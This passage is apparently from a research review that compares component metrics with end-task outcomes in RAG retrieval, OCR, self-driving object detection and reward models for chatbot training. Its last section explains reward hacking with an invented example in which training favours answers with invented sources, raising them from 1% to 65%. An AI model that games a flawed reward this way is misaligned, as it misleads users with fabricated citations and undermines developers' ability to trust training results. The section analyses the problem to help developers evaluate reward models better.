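By contrast, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Beyond Relevance* that retrieval scores can predict how many of the needed facts reach the final text. They paired each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or none, making 15 retrieval systems, and connected each system to several RAG pipelines. In the main test, the pipelines wrote reports in response to 19 detailed requests, using a collection of 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. A language model checked what share of the needed facts each report contained, counting a fact only if the report cited a document that supported it.

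The table shows the correlation of this share with α-nDCG, a retrieval score that rewards distinct facts, and with ordinary nDCG, which uses human judgements of relevance. The "Per request" correlations use all 285 pairs of a request and a retrieval system. The "Averages" correlations use the average scores of the 15 systems.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, per request | nDCG, per request | α-nDCG, averages | nDCG, averages |
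|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then write | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three searches, then write | 0.35 | -0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten searches, then group the facts | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.33 | -0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

For individual requests, counting distinct facts was clearly a better guide than counting relevant documents. For average scores, which a builder would use to choose a retriever, ordinary nDCG did about as well as counting facts in two of the four pipelines. It was also a good guide on a second collection, which had shorter questions. Samuel and colleagues suggest that coverage matters less for short questions because a single very relevant document often answers them.

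The link between retrieval quality and fact coverage weakened in the pipelines where the language model wrote its own search queries. The pipeline with repeated searches covered 49% to 57% of the facts, depending on the retrieval system. The single-search pipeline ranged from 45% with the weakest system to 61% with one of the best. The extra searches therefore raised coverage with the weakest system but lowered it with one of the best.

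Even the 0.81 correlation depends largely on the weakest systems. The systems ranged from plain BM25, which did badly on these requests, to combinations of modern models. Without the three systems with the lowest α-nDCG, the correlation recalculated from the published scores falls to about 0.1. The correlation for another coverage score, nDCG calculated from the needed facts, falls less. It goes from 0.88 to 0.67 without its three weakest systems and to about 0.25 without its four weakest. These are rough figures from about a dozen systems, but they suggest that the scores identify weak retrievers better than they rank good ones.

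The citation rule also strengthened the correlation, because facts the model had learned in training earned no credit unless it could cite them. For the single-search pipeline, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.68 under a second scorer that did not require citations.

Samuel and colleagues evaluated articles that a language model wrote from videos of major events from 2015 to 2023. Across ten retrieval systems, higher α-nDCG correlated with lower coverage (-0.58) but more accurate statements (0.65). They suggest that the model already knew about the events and used the videos mainly to check its facts. However, coverage ranged only from 86.6% to 90.9%, so small differences could have determined the sign of its correlation with α-nDCG.

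### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Bala's 8.5% of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, which is within the range of 0.26 to 0.56 that Samuel and colleagues found for coverage scores on individual requests over both collections. Schwartz and colleagues compared several retrieval scores with the quality of individual answers and found rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.60 for the best score in each test. Retrieval scores are a weak to moderate guide to the quality of individual answers in all three studies.

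Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, found a similar result with a company's own data. The study tested an internal application at the telecommunications company Orange on 96 questions, and two colleagues marked the answers from 1 to 5. Recall measured as the share of the needed words that the retriever returned had a correlation of 0.35 with the marks. Recall measured as whether the retriever returned any passage from the right document had a correlation of only 0.05, since the right document can be thousands of words long.

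Brabant also explains why such correlations are hard to interpret within a single system. Because some questions are easier than others, a metric that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with the marks. Yet it would give every retriever the same score, so it couldn't be used to choose one. To avoid this, testers need several systems, so that they can calculate for each question whether the systems with better retrieval gave better answers, then average the results over all questions.

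*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) contrasts most sharply with Samuel and colleagues. It tested 450 configurations of RAG pipelines and found a correlation of -0.01 between nDCG at 10 and faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer. But an answer that accurately repeats an irrelevant passage can be faithful and useless. The study also varied other stages besides the retriever. Rewriting the question and having a model check the evidence or draft answer affected faithfulness most, while the embedding model affected nDCG most, so the retriever's effect on faithfulness was hard to see.

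| Study | Retrieval score | Result measured | What varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bala | Share of relevant documents found | Match with a short reference answer | Questions and packing methods | Recall explained 8.5% of variance |
| Dimitropoulos | Share of true nearest passages found | Grades and similarity to a reference | Passages replaced by near misses | Almost no change |
| Samuel and colleagues | Distinct needed facts found | Needed facts in a report, with citations | 15 retrieval systems | Correlation of averages 0.81 with one search, 0.29 with repeated searches |
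| Brabant | Share of needed words found | Human marks | 96 questions, one system | Correlation 0.35 |
| Levy and colleagues | nDCG at 10 | Support for claims in the passages | Every stage of the pipeline | Correlation -0.01 |

The findings of Bala and of Samuel and colleagues are compatible. A builder can use a coverage score to reject weak retrievers if the pipeline searches only once and has room for what it finds, but cannot rely on the score to show which answers will be wrong. Dimitropoulos's result does not contradict this, because the near misses may have contained the same facts. Whether they did will remain unknown until someone runs the test without passages.

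Levy and colleagues also give two reasons to distrust retrieval scores from someone else's tests. Three techniques that each improved nDCG would have raised it by 47% if their gains had combined fully, but a pipeline containing all three gained only 17%, probably because their effects partly overlapped. Rankings also changed with collection size. The configuration with the best nDCG among 5,000 and 15,000 documents was no longer best at 25,000, and at 200,000 the configuration that overtook it scored 13.7% higher. A retriever that scores best on a small public test may therefore not be the best one for a company's full archive.

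### Errors in reading the page

If the document reader garbles a page, neither a good retriever nor good packing can restore the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, built the OHRBench test to measure how such errors affect later stages. It has 8,561 page images from fields such as law and finance, and 8,498 questions. The team removed questions that language models could answer without the documents, so that the results would not depend on the models' memory.

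Zhang and colleagues scored retrieval and answering separately and together, and used corrected text as an oracle test. Even the best document reader left the results at least 14% worse than with the corrected text. They also deliberately added two kinds of error to the corrected text. Errors that changed the meaning consistently hurt performance, while differences of format, such as the same table in Markdown or in LaTeX, affected only some retrievers and language models. Better document reading would not be enough to make the answers accurate, since the language models averaged an F1 of only 43.9 out of 100 even when given the corrected text of the right page.

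In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on harder pages. They collected 570 documents from business use, covering 11 kinds of difficult page, and tried ten document readers on them while keeping the passage-cutting program, retriever, reranker and language model (GPT-5) the same. The table gives averages over the ten readers for nine kinds of page. Text accuracy compares a reader's output with a careful human transcription, and another language model judged whether the final answers were correct.

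| Kind of page | Text accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Styling that carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Very high resolution | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Busy backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Old books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables running across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

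The two percentages measure different things, so only their order is comparable. Text accuracy put the nine kinds of page in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.78, or 0.95 without the styled pages. The score therefore worked well except on styled pages, where it missed the errors that mattered.

Sun and colleagues describe a contract that originally allowed ninety days for delivery, with a penalty of $5,000 a day. Someone had struck out both figures and written in sixty days and $2,000. The document reader transcribed every character correctly but lost the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model could not tell which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors. The count of character errors is zero, but the answer is useless. By contrast, the readers made many errors on watermarked pages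 that the language model could correct from context.

To locate the failures, Sun and colleagues compared one reader, PaddleOCR-VL, with perfect text. On very long and very wide pages, the share of the needed evidence that the retriever found fell by about 22 points, and answer accuracy fell by a similar amount, so most of the loss occurred before the text reached the language model. On styled pages, the share of evidence found fell by 11 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41. The retriever usually found the right passage, but the passage no longer showed what was underlined or struck out. Checking only text accuracy and retrieval recall would have missed most of the loss on styled pages.

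The size of the loss on styled pages depends on the questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions for the other kinds of page, but people wrote those for styled pages to ask about features such as underlining and red notes. An application whose users rarely ask about such features would lose less. The comparison with perfect text is also approximate, because Sun and colleagues report 100% answer accuracy with perfect text for every kind of page, but 89.8% on average in a later comparison.

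Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text raised its accuracy on styled pages from 40.3% to 51.6%, but lowered its average over all kinds of page from 73.5% to 52.9%.

Text accuracy could still be a good guide for choosing between document readers if it was measured on the right kind of page. On old books, GPT-4o's text accuracy was 0%, and 8.6% of the answers based on its output were correct. For HunyuanOCR, the figures were 84.7% and 83.5%. Scores on ordinary pages were less reliable. HunyuanOCR came first of the ten readers on OmniDocBench, a standard public test, with an average of 94.1%, but fifth on the business documents, with 68.1%.

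## Object detectors in self-driving cars

The planning software in a self-driving car receives only a list of nearby objects from the object detector, and must choose a path from it several times a second. It therefore has less information for working around errors than a language model reading a badly transcribed page. In 2020, researchers argued that the standard scores for object detectors ignore what matters for driving, and proposed a score based on how a planner reacts to the detector's errors. In a 2023 test in simulated traffic, the standard scores predicted driving performance somewhat better than a score of this kind.

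### From sensors to a path

A 3D object detector takes camera images or readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and produces a list of boxes. Each box has a type (such as car or pedestrian), a position, a size, a heading and a confidence between 0 and 1, and often a speed. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next. The planner then produces waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds, and a controller turns these into steering and throttle.

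The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). The scoring program goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident and tries to match each to a real object of the same type. On nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, a box matches if its centre is close enough to the object's centre. At each point in the list, precision p is the share of boxes so far that match an object, and recall r is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

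AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Suppose a scene has four cars and a detector reports five boxes, which in descending order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed car counts as 0, so average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. *GraphBEV++* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nuScenes benchmark repeats this calculation for each type of object with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all types and limits.

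A box four metres out of place can count as a match, so the benchmark also has a nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which measures how accurate the matched boxes are:

NDS = ½ [mAP + ⅕ Σ (1 − min(1, eⱼ))]

The five errors eⱼ are the average errors in position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), speed (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. A detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 has an NDS of ½ (0.60 + 0.72) = 0.66.

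Neither score depends on what the car is about to do, so both, like word error rate, can give equal weight to errors that are not equally harmful. Missing a parked car far down the road can lower a detector's score as much as missing a pedestrian who is stepping out in front. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles from each nuScenes scene and found that the NDS was roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, and fast or slow.

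### Planning KL divergence

Philion and colleagues proposed using a planner to determine which errors matter. They first trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded car paths. The network takes a map and the positions of surrounding objects over the past two seconds. For each 30-centimetre square around the car, it estimates the probability that the car will be there at each quarter-second over roughly the next four seconds.

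To score a detector, they run this planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's boxes. The first run gives probabilities Pₜ(x) for each time t and square x, and the second gives Qₜ(x). The planning KL divergence (PKL) measures how far the second set departs from the first:

PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) log (Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score is the average over all scenes. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

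In an invented example with one time step and two possible positions, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car drives on and 10% that it stops when it receives the true objects. If the detector reports a nonexistent car directly ahead, the chances become 10% and 90%, and the PKL is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log (1/9), or about 1.76. If the nonexistent car is behind and the chances change only to 88% and 12%, the PKL is about 0.002, although average precision would count both false boxes alike.

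Philion and colleagues then chose scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 answers about 75 scenes, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the survey's name for the car) suggest that some workers misunderstood the task. More importantly, the experiment measured what people think is dangerous, since no car drove using the detections.

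In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar, Philion, Fidler and colleagues applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Across all entries, the PKL and mAP rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so ranking by PKL instead of mAP would have reordered the best detectors.

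Driving conditions also affected the two scores differently. At night, the MEGVII detector's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier roads made planning easier, so missed objects mattered less. PKL was much better when the car was standing still, and worse at intersections. Some of the difficulty at intersections may come from the planner itself, which had no information about the car's destination and so could not predict whether the car would turn left or right. These results show that PKL and mAP measure different things, but finding out which is the better guide requires a driving test.

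### Sixteen detectors in simulated traffic

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, in effect ran a swap test with 16 versions of one component, the lidar detector. They trained eight kinds of detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training. They then installed each version in the same driving system in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, where PlanT, a neural planner, chose the path.

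With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic. The main metric was CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the car's input comes from a recording that its plans cannot affect.

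Schreier and colleagues used a simpler planner-based measure than PKL. They measured the distance in metres between the waypoints PlanT produced from the true objects and those it produced from the detected ones. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the driving results, ignoring the sign.

| Score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
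|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Planner-based: average distance between waypoints | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Planner-based: distance between final waypoints | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The ordinary scores did better than the planner-based ones, especially at predicting collisions. For the Driving Score, the gap is small given that only 16 detectors were compared. The usual approximation gives a plausible range for the true correlation of about 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.47 to 0.92 for the average distance between waypoints. The 16 detectors are eight pairs of related models, half of them only partly trained, and such a wide range of quality tends to raise every correlation.

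Still, the planner-based measure should have had an advantage, because it used the same planner that drove the car. One likely reason it didn't help is that it counts every metre of change in the plan equally. A plan that stops two metres early gets the same score as one that drifts two metres into oncoming traffic, so this measure, too, treats different errors as equally harmful.

Another way to answer the objection about the parked car is to weight objects by how close they are. This raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955 but lowered the correlation between average precision and the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting favours cautious cars, which collide less often but complete less of the route.

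The paper acknowledges that it used only one planner and that the Driving Score is a fairly simple measure. The test also relied on one simulator, which gave the planner its lane and the state of the traffic lights, so errors in perceiving these did not affect the results. There is still a strong practical case for detection scores, because calculating them took about four minutes, whereas driving the routes took three days per detector.

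### Detection scores and driving since 2023

Detectors have improved a great deal since these studies. The best nuScenes test result that Song and colleagues list has an mAP of 0.745, well inside the range where PKL and mAP disagreed in 2020. Papers now often report driving results as well. For example, GraphBEV++, a method for combining camera and lidar data, has detection scores on nuScenes and driving results on two other benchmarks. But a paper about one method cannot show how well detection scores predict driving, because that requires comparing several detectors while keeping the rest of the car unchanged.

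*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three camera-based detectors, each as released and after adaptation to the cameras on the team's own test vehicle. The researchers connected all six versions to two planners and ran 16-second simulations. A run succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the rules and did not stall.

| Detector | Vehicle mAP | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
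|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Autoware's detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Sparse4D, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| True objects (oracle test) | | 89.7% | 56.8% |

The Pearson correlation between mAP and success, calculated from these figures, is 0.95 with PDM-Closed and 0.80 with Diffusion Planner. Without the worst detector, it is still about 0.8 with PDM-Closed but only about 0.1 with Diffusion Planner. Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six imperfect detectors than with the true objects, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that its own mistakes limited its success. With only six versions, these correlations are rough, but they support the first limit that Schreier and colleagues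 named, because the usefulness of a detection score depended on the planner. The simulation was only partly closed-loop, since other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

mAP does not reflect some errors that matter for driving. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) started with perfect detections, added one kind of error at a time, and ran each version in a closed-loop driving simulation with the same planner. They also tested a planning-aware version of mAP that ignores hidden objects and counts an object as missed if the detector places it more than half a metre too far away.

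| Error added | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| All headings wrong by 45° | 100 | 49.7 | 0.654 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

The wrong headings lowered the car's driving score by almost 30% without changing mAP. NDS includes heading, but by its formula an error of 45° lowers it by only about 0.08. The planning-aware score handled headings and the direction of position errors better than mAP. But it gave near and distant errors almost the same score, 24.7 and 25.0, although the near ones lowered the driving score by 0.070 and the distant ones by 0.003. Its half-metre limit is the same at every distance. Real detectors also make many kinds of error at once, so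 success on these artificial cases does not show that the score would rank real detectors correctly.

### Does a planner-based score carry over to another planner?

A planner-based score may reflect the planner it uses more than driving in general. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested this by running a detector on each image at low and high resolution. They used various scores to select the 20% of images expected to benefit most from high resolution, and measured what share of the best possible improvement each selection achieved.

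Choosing by PKL achieved 87% of the possible improvement, measured by how closely the planner's path matched the one it chose with the true objects. This test strongly favours PKL because PKL measures almost the same thing. When the planner's path was compared with the human driver's, the figure was 36%, still higher than for any ordinary detection score. For a simple braking controller, PKL achieved 24%, and a detection score that gives risky objects more weight achieved 58%. The risk-weighted score's lead depended on accurate distances. When the controller used distances estimated from the camera image, PKL achieved 29% and the risk-weighted score 23%.

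Across the data sets and planners, high resolution made the decision itself worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it made any difference. In one image, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software got its position wrong, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily. These results are each for a single decision. Cong and Luong also checked 70 cases in closed-loop simulation, where the effect on a single decision matched the direction of the later result 57% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

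The 2023 finding has therefore held in part. Detection scores still separate poor detectors from good ones, but they are less useful for choosing between good ones, and with some planners they may not help at all. It is less clear whether ordinary scores predict driving performance better than planner-based ones, because none of these later studies compares both kinds of score on a pool of real detectors in closed-loop driving.

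Research on planners, which choose the car's path, shows that a score designed around driving can predict closed-loop performance well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results. The traditional open-loop score, distance from the human driver's path, had no significant rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores across seven planners (-0.36). The NAVSIM benchmark's score, which checks whether a planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

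The parts of the NAVSIM score that sound most relevant to safety were not the best predictors of closed-loop results. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, where slow driving loses points. *iPad* (2025), a paper on another planner, reports that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop results across 20 saved versions, and suggests that this is because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. For software that predicts how other road users will move, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that a score adapted to how critical each situation is matched driving performance more closely than ordinary error measures did.

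A score is thus not a better predictor just because it was designed to resemble the application. PKL, the NAVSIM score and the distance between waypoints were all based on sensible ideas about driving, and only comparison with driving results could show which ideas worked. The driving results need checking too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, was biased towards cars that stand still. Earlier evaluations had reported that models that drove better were less comfortable, but this trade-off was no longer detectable when models were compared at the same speed.

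## Reward models used to train language models

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people could not rate every answer a chatbot writes during training. The reward model is a component of the training process, and the end task is to produce a good chatbot. Unlike in the earlier cases, the component's mistakes change its own inputs. A detector's mistakes do not change which objects are on a road, but training changes a chatbot's answers in response to the reward model's scores, so answers that the reward model overrates become more common.

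### From preference pairs to a trained chatbot

Developers start with preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person, or another AI model, preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to learn scores from such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

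P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the usual goal is to maximise

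average score − λ × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained chatbot and the one that training started from. The constant λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, which helps to preserve what it has already learned.

Developers also use reward models in two simpler ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward model score, so the chatbot does not change. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, which a reward model can label in advance.

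Reward models are usually evaluated as components by their pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The most widely used test of this kind is RewardBench. Most questions in its successor, RewardBench 2, have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%.

### How training makes rare errors common

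In an invented example, a chatbot writes four kinds of answer, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Score from Reward Model G | Score from Reward Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Plainly wrong | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| Subtly wrong | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, with an invented source | 1% | 3 | 0 |

Testers measure pairwise accuracy by pairing correct answers with wrong ones from the untrained chatbot and counting a tie as a mistake. Reward Model G fails only on invented sources, which appear in 1 of every 50 wrong answers, so its accuracy is 98%. Reward Model H cannot distinguish subtly wrong answers from correct ones, and its accuracy is 80%.

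If training fully achieves its goal, the result has a simple form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / λ)

Each extra point of score doubles an answer's relative probability under a strong penalty (λ = 1.44) and multiplies it by ten under a weak one (λ = 0.43).

| | Reward Model G | Reward Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy before training | 98% | 80% |
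| Correct answers, strong penalty | 64% | 63% |
| Correct answers, weak penalty | 32% | 78% |
| Invented sources, weak penalty | 65% | under 1% |

The more accurate reward model trains a slightly better chatbot with the strong penalty but a much worse one with the weak penalty, because the share of answers with invented sources grows from 1% to 65%. If testers drew new pairs from this worse chatbot's answers, Reward Model G's accuracy would be 5%.

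The harm per error therefore varies, although the formula for end-task loss assumes it is constant. Training with an error-free reward model would have produced 67% correct answers under the strong penalty and 91% under the weak one. Each point of Reward Model G's 2% error rate lowered that share by about 1.5 points under the strong penalty and 29 under the weak one. Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal result, and it may never find a very rare kind of answer. But a test set with few such answers cannot show how much they will matter.

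Researchers call this problem reward hacking or over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

### Accuracy and training results in 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how accuracy relates to training results in a synthetic setting where reward models stood in for human judges. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect proxies. For every pairing, they compared the gain in true quality from optimising for the proxy with the gain from optimising for the true measure.

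Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive link, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. The ten reward models differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, so they probably made similar mixes of errors. Reward models from different developers differ in more ways, so accuracy could be a worse guide to their results.

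Wen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a reward model's score were true quality plus independent random noise. If both were normally distributed with equal spread, pairwise accuracy would be 75%, and on average half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality. Less noise would raise both figures, so accuracy alone would predict the result of optimisation. But in some pairings in the experiments, true quality fell as optimisation continued, whereas random noise would only have slowed its rise. A systematic error, such as the high score for invented sources in the example, can cause such a fall.

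Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a swap test with real users. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored the answers to create preference pairs. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each model's pairs with DPO. They put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

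The nine chatbots had Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, each with a margin of about 10 points. The language model scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced the chatbot with the lowest score. The chatbot trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

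Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse chatbots. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart, so the scores covered a narrow range. The result therefore shows that developers could not rely on RewardBench to choose among the best reward models, but not that it fails to identify bad ones. The experiment also used DPO, which fixes the training answers in advance. The results might have differed with PPO, which gives the chatbot more opportunity to drift towards overrated answers.

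### RewardBench 2 and the choice of starting model

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and to predict training results better. It has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several acceptable answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and none overlaps with 20 common language model benchmarks.

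Benchmark scores predicted well how reward models would perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

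They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built from a Tulu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
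| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score, 72.9, also did best in best-of-16 sampling. After PPO with this reward model, however, the language model scored 54.5, hardly better than before training. The result depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same line of models. The Tulu and Llama Instruct models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so even a closely related reward model trained the language model badly. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse, but by less.

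Benchmark scores for the nine well-matched reward models spanned 19 points, but results after PPO spanned only 1.2. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about -0.3. Across all 17 reward models it is 0.72, but this depends on three that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled by reversing labels. Without those three, it is -0.72. A developer using the benchmark could thus have avoided the very bad reward models but would have chosen wrongly among the others.

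Malik and colleagues got similar results with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and other benchmarks had the same weakness. All three reward models from outside the lineage came from a single model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of using the published reward model.

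### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy can predict best-of-N results better than RLHF results. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly always selects the best one. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If two answers have nearly equal scores, training does little to make the better one more likely.

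They measure these differences by reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The average covers the answers that the language model is likely to write, weighted by how likely they are. Razin and colleagues proved that the time training needs to raise quality by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts.

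Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer equally often. One reward model scores them -0.9, 0 and 0.9. Another scores them -0.01, 0 and 0.01, and its scores differ widely only among answers that the language model never writes. Both rank the three answers correctly, but the second reward model's scores for them have 8,100 times less variance, so the minimum time to train the language model with it is about 20 times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

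A reward model can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, because the two write different answers. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every language model. This might help explain the lineage effect in RewardBench 2, though Malik and colleagues did not measure variance in their training runs.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. They used scores from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. They built one of the six to rank every pair of responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with very small differences between the scores in each pair. After one pass through the training prompts, each property had the following correlation with the gain in true quality.

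| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | -0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | -0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy depend on the specially built reward model, which was perfectly accurate but made the language model learn slowly. Razin and colleagues note that the correlation can be positive with other sets of reward models. The figure of 0.94 is also imprecise because it is based on only six reward models.

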